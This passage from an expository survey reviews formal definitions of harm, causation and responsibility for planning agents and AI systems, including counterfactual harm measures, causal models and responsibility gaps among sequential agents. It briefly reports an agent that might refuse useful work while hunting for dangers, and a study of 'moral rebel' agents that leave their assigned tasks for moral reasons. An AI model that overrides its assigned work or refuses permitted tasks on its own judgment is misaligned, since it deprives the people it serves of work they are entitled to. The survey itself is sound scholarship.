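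Weld and Etzioni assume that only the agent causes change. The starting state is then the same as the state that would result if the agent did nothing, so there is no need to choose between them as baselines. In the two-dose case the two baselines differ, at 8 and 6. If the illness worsens by itself, a carer who waits breaks a dont-disturb constraint against severe illness.

A dont-disturb constraint against injury would forbid the first dose and so prevent the cure. A restore constraint gives a better result because the planner first finds a way to reach the user's goal and then adds steps to repair what it has disturbed. If a plan included the first dose, the planner would add the second to heal the injury. The do-no-harm test catches a carer who heals an existing injury and then inflicts it again, but neither constraint does, because the patient was already injured at the start.

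The second half of Asimov's law, about harm through inaction, remained an open problem. Weld and Etzioni point out that an agent trying to prevent all harm would need to know what other people were trying to do. Otherwise it might tidy up while they were still working. It might also refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers.

### Looking for the cause of the harm

In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts*, Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues (2022) object that comparing the initial and final states can lead to blaming the wrong agent. If a hitman shoots someone on the track before the bystander diverts the trolley, the comparison attributes that death to the bystander. They also object to models that list a death among the direct effects of pulling a lever, because this makes pulling it look like shooting someone.

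Asking whether the harm would have occurred without the act doesn't solve the problem, because it fails in cases like the two bullets. Suppose two factories start production at the same time, one making speakers and the other life-saving medicine. Waste from either is enough to leave a village without drinking water, so by this test neither seems to be a cause. The do-no-harm test has the same weakness if each factory's planner treats the other's production as an outside event. Skipping subsets of actions can deal with two sufficient causes within one agent's plan, but not with causes that belong to different agents.

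Sarmiento and colleagues instead adapt the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed for cases of injury. Under this test, an act causes a result if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the result, even if the result would have happened without it.

To apply the test to a sequence of events, we start from the harm and find a smallest set of facts that was enough to bring it about. For each fact, we go back to the event that last made it true. If that was an outside event, we ask what triggered it, and keep going back until we reach someone's action. When the factories start together, both cause the harm. If the speaker factory starts a few hours earlier and its waste alone takes the pollution to the limit, only that factory causes the harm.

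This establishes causes without assigning blame. In another example, an experimental subject receives an electric shock through a circuit with several parallel switches. One person closes a switch. Later, a second person closes another switch at the same moment as a third turns on the power. All three cause the shock. Sarmiento and colleagues considered not counting the second person as a cause, since the first switch was already closed, but decided that this would confuse causation with responsibility. The order of the acts may still reduce the second person's responsibility.

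In the two-dose case, the first dose causes the injury, even if the carer would otherwise have given it in the evening. Withholding the second dose causes nothing, because the definition counts only events as causes of harm. The definition therefore covers the 4 units of loss from the injury but not the 4 from the missing cure. Sarmiento and colleagues plan to add a relation of preventing, because an agent's failure to prevent a harm they could have prevented matters to the moral evaluation.

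Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, use a simpler causal test. A plan fails only if a bad fact holds at the end and one of the plan's actions had that fact as an effect. They give each bad fact a marker, which an action switches on by producing the fact and off by removing it. They then add a condition to the goal that each bad fact must either be absent or have its marker off. An ordinary planner that solves this enlarged problem returns only permissible plans, without replaying subsets.

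By this standard, the Sokoban player who walks past the railway track does no harm. But the model has no outside events, so the modeller has to make the one man's death a direct effect of pulling the lever. Sarmiento and colleagues criticise this shortcut.

Krarup and colleagues also tested whether people can understand such rules. The 245 participants in their analysis read a robot's explanation of its verdict on the classic trolley problem and then predicted its verdict on the footbridge problem. Their predictions differed depending on whether the explanation was deontological, utilitarian or based on doing no harm. Adding a description of the alternative course of action made no statistically significant difference.

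### Several moral theories and uncertain outcomes

All these tests assume that a plan has one definite result. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), Kolker, Dennis and colleagues drop this assumption and also allow for disagreement about which moral theory is right. They judge policies, which specify an action for each state and time. Their method follows a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which we imagine looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes.

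An outcome counts against a policy if, according to some moral theory, another policy could have led to a better outcome and was also the better choice in advance. For example, suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. The company would have reason to regret making the beauty product, but not researching the drug, even if the research failed. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest "non-acceptability", which is roughly the probability of an outcome that counts against the policy under each theory, added up over the theories.

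The main example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla. In a two-hour version, Hal has an 84 per cent chance of dying if he waits. If he steals, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, 15 per cent that only Hal dies, 15 per cent that only Carla dies and 10 per cent that both die. Counting each death as −10, the expected utility is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing. A utilitarian therefore regrets waiting whenever Hal dies, which gives waiting a non-acceptability of 0.84. Under an absolute rule against stealing, every outcome of the theft is unacceptable, so its non-acceptability is 1. If the two theories have equal rank, Hal should wait.

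A more detailed version followed, with 20 ten-minute steps in which Hal might get caught or leave money for Carla. With Hal's and Carla's welfare as separate theories of equal rank, the planner selected a plan in which Hal steals, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked rule against stealing raised this to 0.237 but didn't change the choice. When Carla's welfare took priority, Hal had to wait at home.

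When utilitarianism is the only theory, the procedure gives the same answer as maximising expected utility, because a utilitarian never has this kind of regret about the policy that looked best beforehand. In the two-dose case, its threshold is therefore one half, the same as probabilism's. If the carer is more likely than not to finish, starting is free of this regret even if the patient ends at 2. But this treats the second dose as a matter of chance. If the second dose is part of the policy being chosen, the planner selects both doses.

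The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of a problem, so Kolker and colleagues recommend their method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. They leave the choice of theories to the people who must approve the system. Someone also has to turn those theories into usable rules, and *Principles2Plan* (2025) describes a prototype in which a person and a language model do this together, partly because the same principle can call for different actions in different situations.

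Combining moral theories can also improve results. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compares simulated search-and-rescue agents that may depart from their assigned tasks for moral reasons. Purely utilitarian agents made more unplanned rescues but sometimes left their own tasks unfinished. Agents that followed only deontological rules never broke a rule but made no unplanned rescues. Combining the two kinds of reasoning improved rescue performance overall. Agents that also gave weight to finishing their assigned tasks did substantially better at both rescues and tasks, and still broke no rules.

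## Measuring harm with causal models

Most of the tests for plans give a yes or a no, and they assume that the agent knows how each plan will end. A doctor choosing a drug rarely knows how a patient will respond, and needs to estimate how much harm each option is likely to do across the possible responses. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns the counterfactual comparative account into a formula for estimating this. Soon afterwards, Beckers and colleagues proposed a rival definition. Both definitions use structural causal models.

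### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model fix the values of its exogenous variables, such as whether a patient has an allergy. Every other variable has an equation that gives its value based on its causes. No variable can cause itself, even indirectly, so the exogenous values determine all the others. If we don't know the exogenous values, we assign a probability to each possibility.

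To predict the effect of an action, we replace the equation for that action with the value we have chosen and leave the other equations unchanged. To evaluate a counterfactual about a particular person, we use what actually happened to narrow down the exogenous values, switch the action to its alternative, and recalculate the outcome. This procedure serves roughly the same purpose as Lewis's closest worlds, except that the modeller has to specify in advance which variables depend on which others.

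Richens and colleagues give the example of two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the rest through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive.

In the model, three independent features determine how a patient responds. Half of patients are robust enough to recover without treatment, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. If a patient dies after treatment 1, she must have been resistant and not robust, so she would also have died without treatment. If she dies after treatment 2, we know only that she was allergic. Half of allergic patients are robust, so she had a 50 per cent chance of surviving without treatment.

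### Shortfall from a default action

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, which the user of the formula has to choose. In a drug trial it might be giving no treatment, and in a negligence case it might be following clinical guidelines. If *U* is a number for how well things go for the person, the harm of an action is

harm = expected value of max(0, *U* under the default action − *U* as things turned out)

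The expectation covers everything the default action might have led to, given what actually happened. The maximum counts only the cases in which the default would have been better, so one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss. Swapping the two utilities in the formula gives the benefit. If survival is worth 1, death 0 and the default is no treatment, the two treatments compare as follows.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
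|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected benefit | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0.1 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last row equals the gain in survival over the untreated rate of 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the default action. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the treatments, although doctors favour the first.

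To express the doctors' preference, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from the utility:

harm-penalised utility = *U* − λ × harm

The number λ measures aversion to harm. An agent with λ = 2 accepts an extra unit of expected harm only in return for more than three extra units of expected benefit. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever λ is, while treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ.

Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. Suppose Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her automated assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the $10 trade. With a weak penalty it multiplies the investment, and with a stronger one it cancels the investment to protect her from market swings that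 it didn't cause. Now suppose the assistant instead penalises harm, measured against a default of leaving the investment alone. It multiplies the investment by 20 if the penalty's weight, λ, is below about 12. Otherwise it makes the $10 trade, which can't leave her worse off than the default.

Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to aripiprazole, a drug for schizoaffective patients, using a model that other researchers had fitted to trial data. With a zero dose as the default, average improvement in symptoms was largest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the peak, raising the dose improves symptoms only slightly but adds a good deal of harm, so lowering it could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the improvement by only 2 per cent. These figures depend on how the model treats variation between patients. In the model, part of the random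 variation in outcomes is the same with and without the drug, so it cancels out and adds nothing to the harm.

### Actual causation and a default utility

The simple version of this formula has the usual problem with preemption. Beckers and colleagues avoid it by using actual causation, the relation that holds when one particular event causes another, as defined by co-author Joseph Halpern. To test whether an act caused an outcome, we switch the act to an alternative and see whether the outcome changes, but we may also hold some other variables at their actual values. The cause must not include any part that isn't needed to pass the test.

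The definition is contrastive, like Northcott's and Bontly's. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than a default utility, a level of well-being that serves as the point of comparison.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

An act *strictly* harms someone if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to anything worse than the actual outcome. We evaluate this last condition without holding anything fixed.

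Batman's heart attack meets all three conditions. He was already dead, so the cannonball didn't kill him, and we may hold that fact fixed. If we then remove the heart attack, he lives. The default utility is that of being alive, so the heart attack harmed him. It also strictly harmed him, because without it the cannonball would have left him no worse off than he is. The case of the carer who gives the first dose at noon, but would otherwise have given it in the evening, is similar. If we hold fixed that there was no evening dose and remove the noon dose, the patient ends at 6 instead of 2. The harm is again 4, and the carer's reasons for giving either dose don't matter, although they did on Hanna's account.

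In an example about a self-driving car, an action causes harm but not strict harm. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and will hit it in eight seconds. The system allows its driver, Bob, ten seconds to take control, which is too long, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. A collision would have injured him much more severely. Suppose the only options are steering into the fence and doing nothing, and the default is no injury. If we hold fixed that the car never hit the vehicle, Bob would have been unhurt without the turn into the fence. The turn therefore harmed him, but it did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would actually have led to the worse crash. The manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

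Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes this third option, and Bob is right that he could have swerved, the turn is a strict harm. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, but their definition shows that it is about which options belong in the model. The Bobby Knight case depends on the same question. If the model includes leaving Phil alone, choking him is a strict harm, even if Knight would certainly have done something worse otherwise.

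### Disputes between the two groups

Richens and colleagues handle preemption by measuring harm along particular causal paths. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Alice's theft affects Bob directly and also by preventing Eve's theft. If we measure only the direct path, Alice does Bob the full harm of losing the clubs.

Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom, because nothing in the formula determines which paths to leave out. Richens and colleagues answer with two cases that have the same equations but seem to call for different verdicts. In the first, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the second, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. In both cases, the direct harm is positive and the total harm is zero. Richens and colleagues think the direct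 harm matters for the theft and the total harm for the shooting. This is a good argument that no single formula fits every case, but it also supports the objection, since we need a moral view of the two cases to know which measure to use.

The groups also disagree about harm from doing the right thing. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient suffers a rare allergic reaction, the doctor has surely harmed the patient. Yet if following the guidelines is the default action, the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that no action is harmful compared with itself. Comparing the outcome with how the patient would have fared without the drug gives a harm above zero.

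Their main objection to the rival definition is that it counts some harmless behavior as harm. Suppose a soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter fires. The officer could not have saved the soldier. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have worked, so the officer's inaction counts as harm. It even counts as strict harm, because the soldier would have been no worse off if the officer had swum out. The method that gives the right result for Batman's heart attack gives a doubtful one here, much as Fischer and Ravizza's test does when an unseen observer is ready to release the sharks.

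With a default utility, the definition can also miss a harm that someone else repairs. Suppose Alice steals from Bob, and Eve then gives him the same amount. Bob ends up where he started, so if the default is his original wealth, the theft doesn't count as a harm. To make it count, we would have to raise the default according to the size of the theft. The first dose similarly doesn't count as a harm when the carer goes on to complete the cure, but in that case this is the result we want.

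Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) extend their definition to degrees of harm in *Quantifying Harm*. For each better outcome that the act prevented, they take its utility or the default utility, whichever is lower, and subtract the actual utility. The harm is the largest of these differences. If cure is the default and patients' responses to the two treatments are independent, treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and treatment 2 harms 20 per cent. The 16 per cent are those who die after treatment 1 but would have survived with treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8).

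Richens and colleagues think it odd to call treatment 1 harmful when it never does worse than no treatment. Doctors would normally say it was less effective for those patients. Beckers and colleagues find it odder that, if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody and so does better than one that gives treatment 2. This is a fair objection to minimising harm alone, but the harm-penalised utility also counts the lives saved. On that measure, treating nobody (0.5) beats treatment 2 (0.8 − 0.1λ) only if λ is greater than 3.

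Deciding whether an act did harm under the definition of Beckers and colleagues is at least as hard as applying the do-no-harm test to a plan, because there may be many combinations of variables to hold fixed. Richens and colleagues point out that the definition therefore can't be applied even to their simple model of drug doses, where the dose can take any value in a range. Beckers and colleagues expect most models of real disputes to have few enough variables to check every combination.

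### The two doses with different defaults

We can apply both measures to the two-dose case by treating each course of action as a single choice with a known result. The first two columns of figures use the default action of Richens and colleagues, and the last three use the default utility of Beckers and colleagues.

| Course of action | Default action: no dose | Default action: both doses | Default utility 6 | Default utility 8 | Default utility 10 |
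|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both doses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No dose | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| First dose only (what happens) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

All three original gaps reappear in the bottom row. The gap of 6 comes only from a default utility, since no course of action ends at 8. If we chose the carer's habit of stopping after one dose as the default action, no course would do any harm.

The figures change again if we give each dose its own variable. With a default utility of 10, the first dose does a harm of 4 and withholding the second does a harm of 8, for the same impossible total of 12 as before. With a default of 6, each does a harm of 4, but the whole course also does only 4. A low default limits each harm, but we still count part of the loss twice.

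Beckers and colleagues discuss a two-step case proposed by critics of causal accounts. Barney can take pill A on Monday and pill B on Tuesday. Both together would cure him, pill A alone would partly cure him, and without pill A he would get no better. He takes only pill A, because he wrongly believes that it works best alone. Beckers and colleagues conclude that taking pill A didn't harm him, since he would have been worse off without it. Their definition implies that skipping pill B did harm him, if the default is a full cure. With that default, the carer harms the patient at both steps, because one dose is worse than none, while Barney harms himself only at the second, because one pill is better than none.

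Both groups say that their definitions don't provide a general method for choosing a default, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage. Beckers and colleagues consider a diner who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters rely on tips, the default is plausibly that the waiter gets one, so the diner harms the waiter. In much of Europe that default isn't plausible, even though the equations and the money are the same. Richens and colleagues likewise say that Alice does Bob no harm by not giving him golf clubs, unless she is a shop assistant and he has already paid for them.

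The default can also change which option is less harmful. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, medication keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5), while surgery either cures the patient completely (utility 1) or, with a small probability *p*, kills them (utility 0). If full health is the default, medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of *p*, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.5*p*.

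In these examples, we make the moral judgment when we choose the default. We would choose "both doses" for the carer because we think someone who takes on a treatment should complete it, and "no dose" for a visitor who has no such duty. The formula then measures the shortfall accurately but, like Klocksiem's account, it can't explain the duty we assumed at the start.

### Three treatments in a circle

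Many medical statisticians use a simpler version of the counterfactual measure, the proportion of patients who do worse on a new treatment than they would have on the old one. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that minimising this proportion can produce a circular ranking of treatments. In their invented example, patients with latent tuberculosis have six possible outcomes, ranked from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

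| Treatment | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1): one-sixth of patients | Latent tuberculosis (4): five-sixths |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2): half | Cure with side effects (5): half |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3): five-sixths | Cure without side effects (6): one-sixth |

Suppose a hospital adopts a new treatment whenever it would help at least as many patients as it would harm. Between one-half and two-thirds of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, so the hospital adopts them. Between one-half and two-thirds would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so it switches to those. Between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients are now worse off than they would have been with no treatment, even though each change helped at least as many patients as it harmed.

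The circle arises because the rule counts how many patients gain or lose but ignores how much, so being saved from death counts the same as being spared some side effects. The harm-penalised utility avoids the circle. With one fixed default, every treatment gets a single score, and a ranking by score can't be circular. Even if the hospital makes each newly adopted treatment the next default, a switch has to raise expected utility by more than λ times the expected harm. Expected utility rises with every switch, so the hospital can never return to the treatment it started with.

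But the choice of default still strongly affects the decision. If we use the ranks from 1 to 6 as utilities, all three treatments average 3.5. Any switch would harm some patients without raising the average, so a hospital that is at all averse to harm keeps whichever treatment it already has.

### What trials can't reveal

Sawant and Stensrud's percentages are ranges because nobody can observe how the same patient would fare on both treatments. A trial shows how many people recover in each group, but not whether those who died on the drug would have lived without it.

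The two treatments that each save 80 per cent have identical trial results, which are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2. To calculate a harm of 0 for one and 0.1 for the other, we need to know how the treatments work, for example that treatment 2 kills through an allergy unrelated to the disease. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest using the upper end of the range when the causal model is unknown. This is cautious, but it gives both treatments a harm of 0.2 and so removes the difference the measure was meant to capture.

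The same limit affects a theorem that Richens and colleagues present as the main reason to use counterfactuals. They call an objective factual if we can evaluate it from contexts, actions and outcomes alone, as we can with expected utility or a penalty for risk. They prove that, under mild conditions, every factual objective will favour a needlessly harmful action in some changed environment. An action is needlessly harmful if an alternative does less harm and is at least as good on average. The proof constructs two environments that have the same outcome statistics but differ in who would have done well under the default. A factual objective ranks the actions identically in both, although the less harmful action is different. But an agent that learns only from outcomes can't tell which environment it is in. A counterfactual objective therefore helps only an agent with another source of causal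 knowledge. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI agent's expected harm within the agent's own internal model, which need not match the real causes.

Extra assumptions can sometimes make it possible to estimate counterfactual harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that requires an expert to choose from a shortlist of answers. This improves average accuracy, but it harms someone if the expert would have been right alone and the shortlist leads to a mistake. Suppose that shortening a list never turns a right answer into a wrong one, as long as the list still contains the right answer. The harm is then how often the list omits a right answer that the expert would have chosen alone, which researchers can estimate from experts' unaided answers.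 No experiment can verify this assumption. A weaker version, that shortening the list in this way leaves the expert at least as *likely* to be right, is testable but only puts limits on the harm.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer an "interventionist" definition, which avoids the problem. It counts a treatment as harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the current standard treatment. Researchers can estimate each expected utility from a trial without knowing how any one patient would have fared on both treatments, and the resulting ranking can't be circular.

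The drawback is that the results now depend entirely on the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud keep the order of the six outcomes and change only the distances between them. If cures score 9 and 10 and every form of tuberculosis scores between 3 and 5, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. If latent tuberculosis scores 8 and the most resistant form scores 1, the ranking is reversed. Suitable utilities can produce any ranking of the three treatments. The definition also can't distinguish between the two treatments that save 80 per cent, unless we give a death from the drug a lower utility than a death from the disease.

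A dispute about personalised medicine concerns the same choice. As Beckers and colleagues describe it, Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard rule of treating patients whenever treatment improves the average outcome, while Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want to give extra weight to patients who would die if treated but recover if untreated. Mueller and Pearl's proposal amounts to using the harm-penalised utility with no treatment as the default. If we think that "first, do no harm" makes a death caused by treatment worse than a death from the disease, we have a reason to want the counterfactual measure, even though we can't get it from a trial alone.

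### Harm over repeated decisions

Richens and colleagues' definition of harm applies to a single action, though they expect that it can cover sequences. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) develops a version for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the policy that gives the best total outcome over time. The *harm rate* in a given state is the probability that the chosen action leads to a worse immediate outcome than a reference action would have. The *harm value* is the expected size of that loss.

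In the opening example, four patients can receive either surgery or medication at each of two times. Surgery gives the higher total outcome both times, and choosing it twice produces a combined total of 30. But half of those decisions leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Using surgery first and medication second lowers the combined total to 29 and the share of harmful decisions to one-quarter.

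Li and colleagues' method first estimates the harm rate of each recorded action and subtracts β times that rate from the outcome. It then applies a standard learning algorithm to the adjusted outcomes. They prove that the learned policy comes close to the best possible balance of outcome and harm if there is enough data, the harm estimates are accurate and the algorithm runs for long enough. If the best action is usually clearly better than the next best, the learned policy's harm rate is also close to that of the ideal policy. This doesn't guarantee a low rate, since the ideal policy itself depends on β.

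Li and colleagues tested the method on 8,916 synthetic patients with HIV, each with 60 months of records and four possible drug combinations. A program that ignored harm achieved an average outcome of 6.06 with a harm rate of 0.268. Adding the penalty for harm lowered the harm rate to between 0.065 and 0.130, and the average outcome to between 4.90 and 5.70. The treatments recorded in the data did worse on both measures, with an average outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 0.383. To estimate harm, Li and colleagues had to assume how strongly a patient's outcomes under two treatments are correlated, which no data can show. They repeated the analysis with three correlations, and each time the penalty cut the harm rate by at least about half.

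The method has a more basic difficulty with treatments like the two doses because it compares immediate outcomes. Suppose the outcome of each step is the patient's condition after it. If the reference action is always to give nothing, the first dose is certain to count as harmful, even when the second follows and cures the patient. With a large enough β, the program would never start. Stopping after one dose, however, would count as harmless.

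Li and colleagues also allow a reference *policy*, which can specify a different action in each state. If the policy is to give both doses, giving the first dose is harmless and stopping after it is harmful, which seems right. But a carer who never starts treatment also does no harm by this standard, because skipping the first dose improves the immediate outcome, even though the patient ends 4 below the cure. Comparing the final results of whole policies would correct this, but would require estimating how each patient would have fared through an entire course of treatment they never had.

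## Assigning responsibility when several agents act in turn

Long hospital treatments usually involve several people. If one carer gives the first dose and a colleague is supposed to give the second, we can still measure how much the patient lost, but we also need to know who is responsible for the loss. Computer scientists have proposed several definitions of responsibility for such cases, most of them based on what each agent could have changed or guaranteed.

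### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Suppose Mr B wins an election by 11 votes to 0. He would have won without any one of those votes, so a simple counterfactual test implies that no voter caused his victory. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes measuring how far each voter was from making a difference. A voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before the result depended on that voter. At 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. At 6 to 5, the result already depends on each of the winner's voters, so each has a degree of 1. People who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

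These degrees don't add up to a fixed total. In a 6 to 5 vote, for example, the six winning voters have a combined responsibility of 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) restates the definition and warns that a degree of responsibility doesn't behave like a probability.

An agent's degree of responsibility can depend on which changes we are willing to imagine. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw alone, and her degree is 1. But Billy never misses, so we may think it unreasonable to imagine his rock flying past an intact bottle. We then have to suppose that he didn't throw, which is one change, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2.

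Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the agent could expect to have, given their beliefs before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The carer with the mislabelled bottle is responsible for the injury but has a degree of blame of 0. We can also calculate blame from the beliefs an agent *should* have had, so that a doctor can't escape blame by failing to check a patient's blood pressure.

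### The cost of acting otherwise

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out agents' intentions and the other actions open to them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, take both into account. To measure blameworthiness, they ask how much more likely an action made the bad outcome than some alternative would have, and reduce the result if the alternative was more costly to the agent:

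blameworthiness = increase in probability × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

Neither the increase nor the extra cost can be less than zero. An agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure across all the alternatives. The number *N* must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less the costs matter.

Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Doing nothing raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1. If we set the cost of Bob's death at 90, his blameworthiness is 0.1 when *N* is 100 and 0.91 when *N* is 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect *N* to vary with the situation, so we still have to decide how much sacrifice can be morally required.

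Blameworthiness also applies to each outcome separately. In another example, six people die when an agent doesn't pull a lever. If the agent had pulled it, five would still have died, but the sixth would have had an 80 per cent chance of surviving. The agent isn't blameworthy for the five deaths, but is blameworthy to degree 0.8 for the sixth if pulling the lever would have had no additional downside.

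Under this measure, a group can be highly blameworthy even when each member's blameworthiness is low. If too many fishermen catch all they can, the fish stocks collapse. Each fisherman who reasonably expects the others to overfish also expects his own restraint to make little difference, so his blameworthiness is low. But together the fishermen could have saved the stocks, so the group's blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this result "somewhat disconcerting". They suggest that Chockler and Halpern's degrees might help to divide the group's blame among its members, but leave the problem open.

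### A day carer and a night carer

Now suppose that a day carer decides whether to give the first dose, and a night carer, who knows what the day carer did, decides whether to give the second. The second dose is possible only after the first. As before, the patient ends at 10 with both doses, 2 with the first alone and 6 with neither.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, define responsibility for this kind of sequence. Each agent acts once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier agents did. A rule specifies which combinations of actions are acceptable. An agent is *counterfactually responsible* for a violation if two conditions hold:

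1. The agents' actions together broke the rule.
2. Given what the earlier agents did, this agent had an action that would have guaranteed that the rule was kept, whatever the later agents did.

Suppose the carers give only the first dose. If the rule is that the patient must not end up injured, both carers are responsible. The day carer could have prevented the injury by giving nothing, and the night carer could have prevented it by giving the second dose. But if the rule is that the patient must be cured, only the night carer is responsible, because nothing the day carer could have done would have guaranteed a cure.

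If neither carer gives a dose, the patient isn't cured, but neither carer is responsible. The day carer couldn't guarantee that the night carer would finish the treatment, and the night carer couldn't give the second dose without the first.

Another way to assign responsibility is to ask who removed the last chance of a better result. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, explain that when agents act in turn, an agent is responsible for "seeing to" a harm if their action made it unavoidable. By giving nothing, the day carer sees to it that the patient isn't cured.

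| What the carers do | Harm | Who could have guaranteed otherwise | Who saw to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dose only | Injury | Both carers | Night carer |
| First dose only | No cure | Night carer | Night carer |
| No dose | No cure | Neither carer | Day carer |

At most one agent can see to a given harm, and there is always one if the harm was avoidable at the start and every step was somebody's choice. But the test doesn't count anyone who made the harm likely without making it certain. For example, a day carer who gives the first dose knowing that the night carer never finishes a treatment doesn't see to the injury.

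### Gaps and diffusion

A responsibility gap arises when agents cause a bad outcome for which no single agent is counterfactually responsible. Diffusion of responsibility arises when more than one agent is counterfactually responsible for the outcome. Jiang and Naumov regard both as defects in how a group makes decisions, since diffusion lets each agent blame the others or wait for them to act.

Making people act in turn can prevent cases where a group fails but nobody is responsible. In one example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires a woman and a man from each team to wear the same colour. They choose their costumes separately, turn up in red, white and blue, and are disqualified. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, and both are responsible if neither does. If Ann chooses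 last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if she doesn't.

But no order of acting removes every responsibility gap. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it, and the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency by supporting it. So nobody is counterfactually responsible for the execution, even if the prisoner was innocent. The cure in the two-dose case has the same structure because it needs both carers.

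Jiang and Naumov prove how hard it is to check for these defects when a logical formula describes the rule. The problems belong to classes that extend co-NP by alternating "for every" and "there is". A Π₂ problem has the form "for every *x*, is there a *y* that meets a certain condition?", and a Π₃ problem adds "for every *z*" after the *y*. Checking that a gap never occurs is Π₃-complete. It means showing that for every violation, there was an agent with an action that would have kept the rule for every later response. Checking that diffusion never occurs is Π₂-complete.

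Checking for both defects together is also only Π₂-complete. If every violation has exactly one responsible agent, then the first agent who can guarantee that the rule is kept must settle the outcome, whichever action they take. Otherwise a later agent could share the responsibility. So if the rule can still be kept after this agent has acted, it is certain to be kept, which makes one of the three layers unnecessary. When Ann chooses last, she is this agent.

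### Responsibility for the gap itself

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, propose holding someone responsible for the gap. An agent is second-order responsible for a harm if nobody is counterfactually responsible for it, but the agent could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible if it occurred. For example, if a paper submitted to a conference goes unreviewed because the assigned reviewer ignored it, the reviewer is responsible. If the conference's chair never assigned a reviewer, the chair is second-order responsible. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, there is a second-order gap, for which someone may be third-order responsible.

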